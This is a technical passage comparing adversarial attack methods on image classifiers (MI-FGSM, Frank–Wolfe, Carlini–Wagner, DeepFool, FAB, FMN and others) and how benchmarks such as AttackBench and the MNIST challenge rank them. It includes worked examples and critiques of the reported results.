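The gradient sum starts at zero, the search starts at the original image, and the step size α is ε/T. The decay factor μ sets how much of the previous sum carries over at each step. Dong and colleagues divide each gradient by its ℓ1 norm because the gradients vary in scale from step to step, and a few large ones would otherwise dominate the sum.

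If μ is zero, m_new is the current gradient divided by a positive number, which doesn't change any signs, so the attack is BIM. If μ is 1, every past gradient counts equally. Suppose a pixel's normalised gradients over three steps are 0.004, −0.001 and 0.002. BIM moves the pixel up, down and up again. The running sums are 0.004, 0.003 and 0.005, all positive, so MI-FGSM moves it up three times. The hidden variable in raw gradient descent is a similar running sum, but MI-FGSM still moves every pixel by the same amount.

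Dong and colleagues wanted perturbations that also fool networks other than the one under attack, and momentum helped. With full access to the ImageNet network Inception v3, BIM and MI-FGSM both succeeded 100% of the time. On another network, Inception v4, the same images from BIM succeeded 22.8% of the time and those from MI-FGSM 48.8%.

The Frank–Wolfe attack replaces the projection. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *A Frank-Wolfe Framework for Efficient and Effective Adversarial Attacks*, adapted it from a 1956 method for constrained optimisation. At each step, the attacker finds the point s of the norm ball where the linear approximation of the loss is highest, and moves a fraction γ of the way towards it:

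δ_new = δ + γ·(s − δ).

For an ℓ∞ ball of radius ε, the point s that each step moves toward is ε·sign(g), where g is the gradient. Each step ends at a point between the current perturbation and s, and the ball is convex, so the perturbation never leaves it. If the perturbation starts at zero and the step size γ is 1, the first step reaches ε·sign(g), which is the FGSM perturbation. Chen and colleagues replace g with a running average of gradients, so their version also has momentum.

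We can rewrite the update as δ_new = (1 − γ)·δ + γε·sign(g). It multiplies the existing perturbation by 1 − γ, then adds a sign step of size γε. With a budget of 0.1 and γ = 0.2, a pixel's perturbation of 0.06 rises to 0.068 if its gradient is positive and falls to 0.028 if it is negative, whereas BIM would move it the same distance in either direction. If the gradient never changes sign, the perturbation approaches the limit without reaching it. Starting from zero, its magnitude is 0.089 after ten steps.

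Chen and colleagues regard the smaller perturbation as the main advantage of their method, but an attacker gains nothing by staying well inside the ball in a fixed-budget test. Avoiding projection is more useful for norms such as ℓ1, where projection requires a separate procedure but the best point of the ball changes only one pixel.

Chen and colleagues measure progress by the largest first-order gain in loss still available inside the ball, which for ℓ∞ is ε‖g‖₁ − gᵀδ. This is zero only if every pixel with a nonzero gradient is already at its limit on the side that raises the loss. A clipped sign step leaves the perturbation unchanged under the same condition, so the two attacks have the same stationary points but follow different paths. Chen and colleagues prove that their bound on the remaining gain halves when the number of steps quadruples. The proof assumes a smooth loss, which deep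 networks do not have in general.

### Penalising the size of the perturbation

The attacks so far maximise a loss inside a fixed ball. The Carlini–Wagner attack looks for the smallest successful perturbation instead. It adds the squared ℓ2 size of the perturbation to a measure of how far the network is from an error. *Torchattacks* (2020), which documents a library of attacks, gives the untargeted form:

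minimise ‖δ‖₂² + c·max(z_y − max_{j≠y} z_j, −κ).

The second term falls as the score of the highest-scoring wrong class rises relative to that of the true class. It stops falling once the wrong class leads by κ, so an attacker who wants a confident error can raise κ above zero. The constant c sets how much weight the attack gives to causing an error relative to keeping the perturbation small.

The cat example shows how c works. The "cat" logit leads the "dog" logit by 0.4, and the difference between the two logits' gradients is w = (−1, 1, 2, −1). With κ = 0, the attacker minimises ‖δ‖₂² + c·max(0.4 − wᵀδ, 0). While the network still answers "cat", the gradients of the two terms cancel at δ = (c/2)·w, which reduces the lead by 3.5c. If c is below about 0.114, the search settles at that point and the network still classifies the input correctly. With any larger c, the minimum lies on the boundary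 between the classes, at δ = (−0.057, 0.057, 0.114, −0.057), which has length 0.151.

On a deep network, a value of c that is far too large also weakens the attack, because the first steps then depend on the error and not the distance. Carlini and Wagner use a binary search to find the smallest c that succeeds. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* reports that the distance found with this c is within 5% of the best over all values of c in 70% of cases, and within 30% in 98%. When they compared versions of the attack, they ran 20 rounds of binary search with 10,000 gradient steps each, or 200,000 steps per attempt, while BIM needs 10 steps at a budget of 8.

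The attack is also distinctive in its optimiser and in how it keeps pixel values within range. It uses Adam, a method common in network training that adapts each coordinate's step size to its past gradients. It also replaces each pixel with ½(tanh(u) + 1) and searches over u, which can take any value. The result always lies between 0 and 1, so no clipping is necessary. Carlini and Wagner wanted to avoid clipping because it changes the point outside the optimiser's own update, which can disrupt methods that use information from earlier steps.

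In Carlini and Wagner's experiments, neither Adam nor the tanh substitution made much difference to the quality of the result. Plain gradient descent, gradient descent with momentum and Adam found equally good solutions, although Adam found them much faster. With the logit-gap loss, the average perturbation length on handwritten digits was 3.47 under the tanh substitution and 3.41 under ordinary clipping after each step. It was 4.11 when they put the clipping inside the loss, where a pixel beyond its range has no gradient to bring it back. The choice of loss mattered far more, since the best and worst of the seven they tried differed threefold.

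### Stepping to the decision boundary

DeepFool has neither a penalty nor a step size to tune. It treats the network as linear around the current point and calculates the distance to the boundary with each wrong class k:

distance_k = |z_k − z_y| / ‖∇z_k − ∇z_y‖_q,

where q belongs to the dual norm, as in the previous section. It then moves straight to the nearest of these boundaries. If the network still gives the right answer there, DeepFool recalculates and moves again, and it stops at the first error. For the cat under ℓ2, "dog" is 0.4/2.65 = 0.151 away and "ship" is 1.6/4 = 0.4 away. The attack moves towards "dog", and because this network really is linear, the first step gives the same perturbation as the Carlini–Wagner attack. The ℓ∞ version of the formula gives 0.4/5 = 0.08 for "dog" and 1.6/8 = 0.2 for "ship", the thresholds from the first section.

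DeepFool uses the logit gap as its loss and also steps in the direction of steepest ascent for the chosen norm. It differs from BIM mainly in setting the length of each step from the remaining gap. It needs a gradient for every class, which takes little computation with ten classes but a great deal with ImageNet's thousand.

On a curved boundary, DeepFool can end up further from the original image than necessary, because each step moves towards the boundary nearest to the current point and nothing draws the search back towards the original. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (Croce and Hein, 2020) corrects this with an attack called FAB. At each step, FAB projects both the current point and the original image onto the linearised boundary and takes a weighted average of the two projections. The original image's projection gets more weight when the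 current point is still far from the boundary, up to a fixed maximum. FAB's projections respect the pixel range exactly, whereas DeepFool projects first and clips afterwards.

After each success, FAB also shrinks the perturbation by 10% and continues from there. Suppose that earlier steps have reached the perturbation (0.6, 0.9) and that the boundary is now the line δ₂ = 1. DeepFool moves to (0.6, 1) and stops, with an ℓ2 length of 1.17. The boundary point nearest the original image is (0, 1), at a distance of 1. FAB gives that point a weight of 0.09 here, so it moves to (0.55, 1), with a length of 1.14. If we count a point on the boundary as an error, FAB then steps back to (0.49, 0.9) and repeats the process, and the next boundary point has a length of 1.09. After ten rounds the length is 1.004.

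FAB moves slightly past the estimated boundary at each step and finishes with a short search along the line between the best adversarial example and the original image. Like DeepFool, it estimates the distance to the boundary as a ratio of logits to their gradients. Multiplying every logit by the same number therefore doesn't change the distance, although it can shrink the gradient of the cross-entropy loss almost to zero.

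### A radius that moves

Two other minimum-norm attacks are much closer to PGD. The decoupled direction and norm attack (DDN), from 2019, works under ℓ2. It takes a step of set length along the gradient, then shrinks a target radius by a small percentage if the current image fools the network, or grows it by the same percentage if not. DDN then rescales the perturbation to exactly that radius, so the gradient determines only the perturbation's direction.

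The fast minimum-norm attack (FMN), which the first section described briefly, extends this idea to the ℓ∞, ℓ1 and ℓ0 norms. Mura, Floris and colleagues (2024), in *HO-FMN*, write its radius rule as

ε_new = (1 − γ)·ε after a success, and (1 + γ)·ε after a failure.

FMN then takes a gradient step on the logit gap and projects the perturbation onto the ball of the new radius, which leaves smaller perturbations unchanged. An earlier paper on the same attack, *Improving Fast Minimum-Norm Attacks with Hyperparameter Optimization* (2023), calls this update a "PGD-step". In Mura and colleagues' version, γ starts at 0.05, so a radius of 0.1 becomes 0.095 after a success and 0.105 after a failure. Near the boundary, the radius therefore moves back and forth. Both γ and the step size shrink over the run, which lets the radius settle.

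One can also turn any fixed-budget attack into a minimum-norm attack by rerunning it with different budgets. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) does this to compare the two kinds on equal terms. It starts with an ℓ∞ budget of 1/255, doubling it if the attack fails and halving it if the attack succeeds, until it has one budget that works and one that doesn't. It then narrows the range by binary search. FMN in effect combines the budget search with the attack itself, adjusting the budget at every gradient step instead of after every complete attack.

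### Which differences matter

The table collects the usual settings, with the first five attacks in their ℓ∞ form and the others in their ℓ2 form.

| Attack | Loss | Start | Direction | Step size | Constraint on size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | cross-entropy | original image | sign of gradient | ε, once | met automatically |
| BIM | cross-entropy | original image | sign of gradient | small, fixed | clipping |
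| PGD | cross-entropy | random point in ball | sign of gradient | small, fixed | clipping |
| MI-FGSM | cross-entropy | original image | sign of summed gradients | ε/T | met automatically |
| Frank–Wolfe | cross-entropy | original image | towards best point of ball | fraction γ of the way | met automatically |
| Carlini–Wagner | logit gap plus squared size | original image | chosen by Adam | chosen by Adam | penalty |
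| DeepFool | logit gap to nearest class | original image | towards linearised boundary | estimated distance | none; stops at first error |
| FAB | logit gap to nearest class | original image, random on restarts | as DeepFool, with a pull towards the original | estimated distance, slightly extended | step back after success |
| DDN | cross-entropy | original image | rescaled gradient | shrinking | moving radius |
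| FMN | logit gap | original image | rescaled gradient | shrinking | moving radius |

Several of these differences are small. BIM and PGD differ only in the starting point, and momentum helps mainly when the attacker transfers the result to another network. Three others matter more. On a deep network, FGSM differs from the other attacks because it doesn't recompute the gradient. Attacks with different losses also differ in what they optimize. Finally, an attack with a fixed perturbation budget shows only whether it succeeded within that budget, while one that minimizes the perturbation returns a distance. This last difference is partly one of convenience, since repeating a fixed-budget attack while searching over budgets also gives a distance.

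Settings that an attack's name doesn't specify can matter as much as the choice of attack. Cinà and colleagues score attacks by how close they come to the smallest perturbations found by any attack in their benchmark, with 100% the best possible score. On CIFAR-10 under ℓ1, the original code for APGD, a PGD variant that adapts its step size, scored 90.9%, while another library's version scored 26%. That version defaulted to five random starts instead of one, so it used up the permitted network evaluations before trying smaller perturbation budgets.

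Cinà and colleagues also looked for features that the best attacks share. Nearly all of them normalise the gradient or take the steepest ascent step, and most reduce the step size as they go. Only a few use Adam or momentum, which agrees with what Carlini and Wagner found about optimisers. But a ranking like this is weak evidence about any single feature, because the attacks differ in several ways at once.

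### Taking the attacks apart

*The Space of Adversarial Strategies* (Sheatsley, Hoak and colleagues, 2022) separates the parts of known attacks and recombines them. It divides an attack into two layers. The "surface" turns the network's derivatives into a direction, and the "traveler" uses that direction to move the image.

The gradient of the loss surface is computed from the Jacobian, a table of how strongly each pixel affects each of the network's outputs. For the cat network, the table has three rows, one for each logit, and four columns, one for each pixel. The gradient is a weighted sum of the rows, and the loss sets the weights. Cross-entropy, for example, weights the "cat", "dog" and "ship" rows by −0.47, 0.36 and 0.11, which gives the gradient from the first section.

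An optional "saliency map" then combines the information about the classes differently. One comes from JSMA, an older attack that changes a few pixels at a time under ℓ0. In the version of Sheatsley and colleagues, a pixel counts only if it pushes the true class in one direction and the other classes, taken together, in the opposite direction. For the cat, only the third pixel meets this test. DeepFool's step to the nearest boundary is another saliency map. Finally, the surface adapts the result to the norm by taking signs for ℓ∞, rescaling for ℓ2, or keeping only the largest entry for ℓ0.

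The traveler decides whether to begin at a random point, whether to use the tanh substitution and which optimiser to run. Together the two layers have six components:

| Layer | Component | Options | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surface | Loss | cross-entropy, Carlini–Wagner loss, a rescaled logit gap, true class's logit alone | 4 |
| Surface | Saliency map | JSMA, DeepFool, none | 3 |
| Surface | Norm | ℓ0, ℓ2, ℓ∞ | 3 |
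| Traveler | Random start | on, off | 2 |
| Traveler | Change of variables | on, off | 2 |
| Traveler | Optimiser | plain gradient steps, Adam, APGD's momentum rule, FAB's backward step | 4 |

Multiplying the options gives 4 × 3 × 3 × 2 × 2 × 4 = 576 attacks. Eight of them correspond to known attacks: BIM, PGD, JSMA, DeepFool, Carlini–Wagner, FAB and two forms of APGD. The other 568 were new combinations of parts from existing attacks.

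Sheatsley and colleagues treat a named attack as one choice of components because most components are compatible with one another, so a researcher can change one and keep the rest. The original papers seldom changed one component at a time. PGD and the Carlini–Wagner attack differ in five of the six components, all but the saliency map. If one of them does better on some network, the comparison cannot show whether the loss, the norm, the starting point, the tanh substitution or Adam was responsible. The 576 attacks include ones that change each of these alone.

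The scheme simplifies some of the original attacks. Sheatsley and colleagues changed JSMA's map so that it no longer depends on a target class. They also removed the pull towards the original image from FAB's optimiser and kept only the backward step, reasoning that the pull makes no sense for attacks that do not project onto a boundary. Some combinations are inherently poor. For instance, a random start under ℓ0 changes most of the pixels at once, using up most of the budget before the search begins.

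The six components also leave out the moving radius of DDN and FMN, although Sheatsley and colleagues suggest that the norm component could accommodate it. Mura and colleagues similarly split FMN into parts, letting the user replace its loss, its optimiser and the schedule that shrinks its step size. For each combination, they automatically search for the settings that give the smallest median perturbation on the network under test. They repeat the search for each new network because the best settings can change.

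## How close are the results of the named attacks when measured?

In their 2019 guide to testing defences, Carlini and colleagues advised against running many nearly identical attacks on the same network, because evaluators gain little from it. Their example was BIM and PGD, which differ only in PGD's random start. MI-FGSM is also similar, so surviving all three attacks is closer to passing one independent test than three. An evaluator learns more by running one of them together with an attack that works differently.

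When researchers run the iterative attacks on the same network with the same budget, the results usually differ only slightly. Larger differences tend to come from the loss, the software library or a step that does not suit the norm.

### Do the attacks fool the network on the same images?

Two attacks can leave a network with the same accuracy and still fool it on different images. *SDM* (2026), which introduces an attack of that name, compared PGD and the Carlini–Wagner attack on CIFAR-10, running each for 500 steps with a budget of 8/255. Both attacks fooled the network on 54.71% of the images, PGD alone on another 1.84%, and the Carlini–Wagner attack alone on another 1.57%. Their total success rates differ by only 0.27 percentage points, but only one of the two attacks succeeded on 3.41% of the images. Adding the Carlini–Wagner attack to PGD would therefore lower the measured robust accuracy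 by 1.57 points, which can't be calculated from the two totals alone.

The Carlini–Wagner attack had the same budget and step size as PGD in this test, so it was probably PGD with a logit-gap loss rather than the original penalty method. If so, the disagreement comes mainly from the loss.

APGD overlapped with PGD even more. It missed fewer than 0.03% of the images that PGD found and added 0.73%, or about 73 images in a test set of 10,000. *SDM* concludes that APGD belongs to a new generation of attacks, but 73 images are weak evidence for that, especially since APGD had ten restarts of 50 steps each and PGD had a single run of 500 steps.

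*Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. It uses PGD with a fixed step size and ends a run once the search starts to repeat itself. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 networks, this attack often had a higher success rate than APGD, and on ImageNet most of its results were within 1% of published AutoAttack scores. The paper argues that the original comparison between APGD and PGD used a weaker version of PGD than necessary. Since the ranking of the two attacks depends so much on their settings, the difference between them is probably small.

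On very simple models, a single-step attack such as FGSM can match PGD. *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget* (2026) compares the two by AUC, the probability that a model scores a random positive case above a random negative one. For a small neural network, a budget of 0.3 lowered the AUC from 0.911 to 0.7321 under FGSM and to 0.7314 under PGD. For logistic regression, a linear model, the results agreed to the reported precision, as expected when the signs of the gradient never change. The paper warns that such agreement does not prove either attack optimal. The agreement also doesn't carry over to deep networks, where FGSM is much weaker than PGD.

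### How much budget do 192 attacks need?

Sheatsley and colleagues ran their 576 combinations of attack components on MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, with 192 attacks for each of three norms. Every attack had 1,000 steps, although most converged in under 100. They recorded the smallest budget at which accuracy fell below 1%, taking the median of ten trials. On a pixel scale from 0 to 1, these were the results under ℓ∞:

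| Rank | Attack | Budget needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | APGD's momentum rule with DeepFool's saliency map and cross-entropy, no random start | 0.22 |
| 17 | APGD-DLR | 0.24 |
| 40 | BIM | 0.28 |
| 48 | APGD-CE | 0.29 |
| 49 | PGD | 0.29 |
| 135 | BIM with Adam and the tanh substitution | 0.97 |

The remaining 57 attacks never brought accuracy below 1%. APGD-CE is APGD with cross-entropy as the loss, and APGD-DLR instead uses the logit gap divided by the difference between the highest and third-highest logits.

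Several of the named attacks differ in only one component, so the table shows roughly how much each component contributes. PGD and APGD-CE differ only in the optimiser and need the same budget to two decimal places. Removing PGD's random start gives BIM and lowers the budget by 0.01. Changing APGD's loss from CE to DLR lowers it by 0.05, more than the other two changes combined. The best of the new combinations needs 0.02 less than APGD-DLR, a reduction of about 8%.

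Sheatsley and colleagues attribute most of the spread among all 192 attacks to the tanh substitution. The weakest successful attack combines it with Adam, but Adam probably isn't the cause of the weakness. Across all datasets and norms, Adam did better in half of its 503 statistically significant comparisons with other optimisers, more than any other optimiser. The tanh substitution did worse in all 86 of its significant comparisons.

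A possible reason is that the substitution makes dark pixels move less than grey ones. With x = ½(tanh(u) + 1), a small change in u changes a pixel of brightness x by 2x(1 − x) times as much. This factor is 0.5 for a mid-grey pixel and about 0.02 for one with brightness 0.01, so equal sign steps in u move the grey pixel about 25 times as far. Under ℓ∞ the attacker wants to move every pixel by the same amount, but most pixels in a picture of a digit are black or nearly so. Carlini and Wagner found that the substitution did little harm in their ℓ2 experiments, where the best perturbation is uneven.

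Requiring accuracy below 1% makes the result depend on the few images that are hardest to attack. Under ℓ2, DeepFool and FAB cut accuracy steeply at a budget close to zero, but neither reached 1%, so both count as failures in the ranking. The Carlini–Wagner attack reached 1% with a normalised budget of 0.24. The best ℓ2 attack, essentially APGD-DLR with an ℓ2 step and no random start, needed only 0.12. Known attacks therefore left more room for improvement under ℓ2 than under ℓ∞, at least by this criterion.

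Sheatsley and colleagues also compared attacks over the whole range of budgets. They took the lowest accuracy any attack achieved at each budget, and scored each attack by the area between its accuracy curve and the curve of these lowest values. No single attack was best at every budget. Under ℓ∞, the ranking on MNIST was almost the same as on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures in the same format, but the ranking on CIFAR-10 did not resemble the ranking on any other dataset.

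Adversarial training could also change the ranking. On MNIST under ℓ2, the ten best attacks against an ordinary network had a median rank of 445th out of 576 against an adversarially trained one. Ranks can exaggerate small differences. In the table, APGD-DLR and PGD are 32 places apart but differ by only 0.05 of budget. A fall to 445th is harder to explain this way, and it suggests that a result from an undefended network is a poor guide to which attack to use on a defended one.

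### How much did four years of new attacks gain?

Mądry and colleagues published one of their adversarially trained digit networks as a public challenge in 2017. Attackers could change each pixel by up to 0.3 and had to submit perturbed versions of all 10,000 test images. The white-box leaderboard opened in November 2017, after the weights became public, and the challenge stopped taking submissions in May 2022. Ecosyste.ms' *MNIST Adversarial Examples Challenge* holds a copy, from which these entries come:

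| Attack | Date | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM, cross-entropy | November 2017 | 96.36% |
| PGD, 100 steps, Carlini–Wagner loss | November 2017 | 93.04% |
| PGD, 100 steps, cross-entropy | November 2017 | 92.52% |
| The same with Carlini–Wagner loss and 50 restarts | November 2017 | 89.71% |
| The same with cross-entropy and 50 restarts | November 2017 | 89.62% |
| Logit difference with the best target class | May 2018 | 88.85% |
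| Distributionally Adversarial Attack | August 2018 | 88.79% |
| Interval Attacks | February 2019 | 88.42% |
| MultiTargeted | August 2019 | 88.36% |
| Square Attack | January 2020 | 88.25% |
| PGD with Output Diversified Initialization | February 2020 | 88.13% |
| PCROS Attack | October 2020 | 88.04% |
| Guided Local Attack | August 2021 | 88.00% |

Nearly four years of submissions lowered the accuracy from 89.62% to 88.00%, which is 162 more misclassified images. Restarting ordinary PGD 50 times had already added 290. The first outside submission, which attacks the logit difference for a well-chosen target class, accounted for nearly half of those 162 images. The other eleven submissions together added only 85.

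Switching between cross-entropy and the Carlini–Wagner loss changed the result by 0.52 points in a single PGD run but by only 0.09 points with 50 restarts. Replacing FGSM with a single run of PGD changed it much more, by 3.84 points with cross-entropy.

These comparisons do not hold computation fixed. Fifty restarts take 50 times as much computation as one run, and the leaderboard doesn't list how much the other attacks used. People also tuned their submissions on the same network and images, so some of the last few dozen misclassified images may be due more to that tuning than to a better method. The leaderboard's dates are not fully reliable either, since the 88.06% entry is dated 29 February 2019, and 2019 was not a leap year.

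Square Attack searches at random and uses no gradients, yet its result was within 25 images of the best. This makes it the most informative of the later entries, because agreement between such different methods is better evidence that few errors remain than agreement between BIM and PGD would be.

### AttackBench

The leaderboard covers one network, and its entrants could use as much computation as they liked. *AttackBench*, a 2024 benchmark by Cinà and colleagues, limits every attack to 2,000 forward and backward passes per image. It tests 102 implementations of 20 attacks, taken from six software libraries and from the original code, on five CIFAR-10 and four ImageNet classifiers, some ordinary and some defended. Each implementation runs with its default settings, apart from changes needed to fit the limit.

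The benchmark records the smallest successful perturbation that each attack finds for each image. Taking the smallest over all attacks gives the "empirically best" attack. If ρ is the accuracy on unaltered images and ρ_a(ε) is the accuracy that attack a leaves at budget ε, the optimality score is

score = ∫(ρ − ρ_a(ε)) dε / ∫(ρ − ρ_best(ε)) dε,

with both integrals running from zero to ε₀, the budget at which the empirically best attack leaves no image correctly classified. An attack scores 100% if it always finds the smallest known perturbation and zero if it finds none within ε₀.

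In the five-image example from the first section, the smallest distances are 0.02, 0.05, 0.08, 0.15 and 0.30, so ε₀ is 0.30. Each image contributes ε₀ minus the distance found, and these contributions add up to 0.90 for the best attack. An attack whose perturbations are all 10% too large totals 0.87, which is a score of 96.7%. If the last image had a smallest distance of 1.00 instead of 0.30, the same attack would score 99.2%. A few very robust images can therefore make all the scores similar, and a gap of two or three points may correspond to a larger difference in perturbation size.

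The table shows some of the ℓ∞ scores on CIFAR-10 for an ordinary network, one with adversarial training and extra data, and one whose defence obscures the gradients. The last column shows the average over all five networks.

| Attack and code | Ordinary | Adversarially trained | Obscured gradients | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APGD, original | 99.0% | 98.4% | 93.2% | 97.5% |
| BIM, Foolbox | 98.4% | 98.0% | 83.5% | 94.6% |
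| PGD, AdvLib | 96.9% | 95.9% | 81.9% | 93.2% |
| FMN, original | 97.0% | 98.7% | 81.1% | 90.4% |
| FAB, AdvLib | 97.7% | 98.4% | 0.6% | 78.3% |
| FGSM | 56.2% | 60.3% | 51.8% | 62.9% |

On the first two networks, all the iterative attacks in the table score within 2.8 points of one another, although two of them minimise the perturbation and three maximise a loss within a budget. FGSM scores far lower. The attacks' scores differ much more on the third network, where FAB almost completely fails. On ImageNet, the five leading ℓ∞ attacks score between 97.0% and 99.2%.

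Only a few attacks do well throughout. APGD and its targeted version, which tries several wrong classes in turn, lead under ℓ∞. DDN ties with APGD under ℓ2, where the five best attacks are within 2.1 points on CIFAR-10. PDPGD, which treats the norm limit and misclassification as two linked problems, leads narrowly under ℓ1 on the same dataset. The lead is much larger under ℓ0, with σ-zero at 98.4% and FMN second at 85.3%. No attack averages 100%, so even the leaders sometimes miss a smaller perturbation that another attack finds.

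### The same attack in different libraries

APGD's drop from 90.9% to 26% under ℓ1 comes from the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART). PGD varies less across libraries. Its average ℓ∞ scores over the five CIFAR-10 networks are 93.2% for AdvLib, 91.2% for Foolbox, 89.4% for TorchAttacks, 89.1% for DeepRobust and 88.2% for ART. This five-point spread for one attack is wider than the 2.9-point gap between APGD and BIM in the table.

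Neither the original code nor any single library is always the safe choice. On ImageNet under ℓ∞, APGD scored 97% in AdvLib and 39.1% in its original version. Cinà and colleagues point out that AdvLib defaults to the DLR loss and the original code to cross-entropy. The difference in loss functions seems unlikely to explain the whole gap, since the two versions averaged 96.2% and 97.5% on CIFAR-10.

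The TorchAttacks version of APGD fails more obviously. It scored 98.5% when it processed one CIFAR-10 image at a time, but in the main experiments, with batches of 128, it made one forward pass and never computed a gradient. Its success rate on the adversarially trained network was 7.6%, which is the network's ordinary error rate. The benchmark still gives this run an optimality score of 63.2%, above FGSM's 60.3%, although the formula should give zero to an attack that changes nothing. Low scores in the benchmark are therefore somewhat doubtful, but high scores are more reliable because those attacks succeeded on nearly every image.

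*Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) summarises the benchmark without new experiments and names σ-zero, DDN, PDPGD and APGD as the consistent leaders. It attributes APGD's 90.9% under ℓ1 to AdvLib, but this looks like a mistake, because the scores for the individual networks average about 91% for the original code and 81% for AdvLib.

### A test that PGD loses to Frank–Wolfe

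Korotkova and Katrutsa report a clear defeat for PGD. In December 2025 they compared it with several Frank–Wolfe attacks under ℓ1 and found that Frank–Wolfe reduced accuracy more and took less time. The CIFAR-10 results for a ResNet-56, which classifies 94.37% of unaltered images correctly, were as follows at the largest budget, 64/255:

| Steps | Accuracy after PGD | Accuracy after Frank–Wolfe | Values changed by PGD | Values changed by Frank–Wolfe |
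|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.26% | 92.88% | 2,937 | 1 |
| 5 | 94.20% | 92.25% | 2,947 | 2.4 |
| 10 | 94.19% | 92.08% | 2,957 | 2.8 |

The two attacks use the same number of steps but may not be equally well tuned. Korotkova and Katrutsa give the usual step rule for Frank–Wolfe, γ = 2/(k + 2), but their account of the experiments gives no step size for PGD. The ℓ1 budget of 64/255 is also tiny. It lets the attacker change one colour value of one pixel by a quarter of its range, or all 3,072 values by about a fiftieth of one brightness level each in an 8-bit image.

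A more basic problem is that this version of PGD changed nearly all the values, while the best ℓ1 step changes only one. For a gradient with 3,072 normally distributed entries, spreading the step evenly across all of them gains only about a fifth as much as the best ℓ1 step.

Frank–Wolfe's first step uses γ = 1, so it is the steepest ascent step. PGD with the right ℓ1 step would have made the same move and left the same accuracy of 92.88%. The experiment is good evidence for fitting the step to the norm, but it doesn't show that avoiding projection makes an attack stronger. Away-step and momentum versions of Frank–Wolfe did not do meaningfully better than the plain version, leaving accuracies of 92.10% and 92.13% after ten steps.

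Korotkova and Katrutsa report a similar win on a vision transformer, a different type of network, but the ten-step figures look like a copying error. At the largest budget, the transformer's reported accuracy is 97.21% after five Frank–Wolfe steps and 92.08% after ten. All four accuracies in the ten-step row, and the average number of changed values, are identical to those for the ResNet-56.

### Transfer to another network

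Attacks that perform equally well on one network can perform very differently when their perturbed images are used on another. In 2017 tests by Dong and colleagues, adding momentum to BIM more than doubled its success rate on a second network. In tests by Yang and colleagues, raw gradients did 14 points better than gradient signs. Neither change helped on the network used to make the images.

The MNIST challenge tested FGSM and PGD on the same target network. Before the target's weights became public, attackers had to compute their perturbations on other networks. When they used a public, adversarially trained network as the source, the target's accuracy was 97.66% under FGSM and 97.79% under PGD. When attackers later had the target's own gradients, its accuracy was 96.36% under FGSM and 92.52% under a single run of PGD, an advantage of nearly four points for PGD that was absent in the transfer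 attacks.

The choice of source network mattered more. PGD perturbations computed on an ordinarily trained network left the target with 96.81% accuracy. Those computed against three adversarially trained copies of the target left it with 93.54%, only about one percentage point higher than a white-box PGD run. A perturbation computed to fool three networks at once cannot depend much on the peculiarities of any one of them.

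PGD can do clearly worse than FGSM when attacks are transferred to another model. *Beyond the Efficiency-Efficacy Dilemma* (2026) used a neural network to compute changes to malware data, then tested them on a random forest, a classifier made of many decision trees. FGSM succeeded more often at every budget tested, with a best rate of 52.89% compared with 45.19% for PGD. The experiment doesn't show whether PGD's extra steps fit the perturbation too closely to the source network, which is the usual explanation, or whether PGD used less of its budget, since its perturbations were 21.4% smaller on average.

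Transfer also helps explain why researchers keep publishing such similar variants. On an undefended network, BIM with a normal budget already succeeds on almost every image, so a new attack can do little better. Success on a second network is often far below 100%, leaving more room for improvement. *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* lists many momentum attacks designed to improve transfer, including NI-FGSM, VMI-FGSM, EMI-FGSM and IE-FGSM. NI-FGSM computes the gradient a little further along the attack's current direction.

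The same 2025 paper adds AdaMI, which replaces the sign of the summed gradients with each pixel's sum divided by a running estimate of that sum's recent size. A pixel whose direction has been steady therefore moves further than one whose direction keeps changing. The paper reports that this improves transfer for several existing attacks and that, as far as the researchers know, a version combined with NCS, another recent attack, transfers best of all optimisation-based methods. An evaluator with white-box access has little reason to add each of these attacks to a test, because fooling a second network more often does not mean finding more errors on the first.

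## Why do different variants reach nearly the same loss?

Two iterative attacks on the same network can reach nearly the same loss because they take the same steps, because they take different steps to the same perturbation, or because they end at different perturbations that raise the loss by about the same amount. Which of these happens depends largely on how the network was trained.

### Steps that ignore the length of the gradient

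The sign step and the rescaled ℓ2 step both discard the gradient's overall scale. Suppose an attacker replaces the loss L by h(L), where h is a function that always rises with L. By the chain rule,

∇h(L) = h′(L)·∇L,

and h′(L) is a single positive number that multiplies every entry. The signs and the direction stay the same. If two attackers maximise L and h(L) from the same start with the same step size, they visit exactly the same points. For example, maximising the cross-entropy −log p_y and minimising p_y itself give identical attacks, although their raw gradients differ in length by a factor of p_y.

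With two classes, cross-entropy is also an increasing function of the gap between the wrong logit and the true one, so the cross-entropy and logit-gap attacks coincide. With more classes they can differ, because cross-entropy includes every wrong class, while the logit gap includes only the leading one. For the cat, the logit-gap gradient is (−1, 1, 2, −1) and the cross-entropy gradient is (−0.57, 0.14, 0.93, −0.14). These gradients have the same signs but different directions, so the attacks take the same first ℓ∞ step but different first ℓ2 steps. If the "ship" logit were 1.2 instead of 0.5, the cross-entropy gradient would change sign at the second and fourth pixels, and the first ℓ∞ steps would differ too.

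Multiplying all the logits by a large constant removes this difference, because the leading wrong class then outweighs the others. *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization* derives the corresponding limit for targeted attacks. In practice, a large constant can also make the gradient so small that the computer rounds it to zero, so the attack has no gradient sign to use for its step.

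Mądry and colleagues in effect tested the invariance. They attacked their hardened digit classifier using PGD with the Carlini–Wagner loss, once in standard form and once with κ = 50, which keeps pushing after the network errs until the error is very confident. The two losses have the same gradient until the network errs, so they should fool nearly the same number of images. After 40 steps, the classifier's accuracy was 94.0% with the standard loss and 93.9% with κ = 50. It was 93.2% with cross-entropy, which is not an increasing function of the logit gap when there are ten classes.

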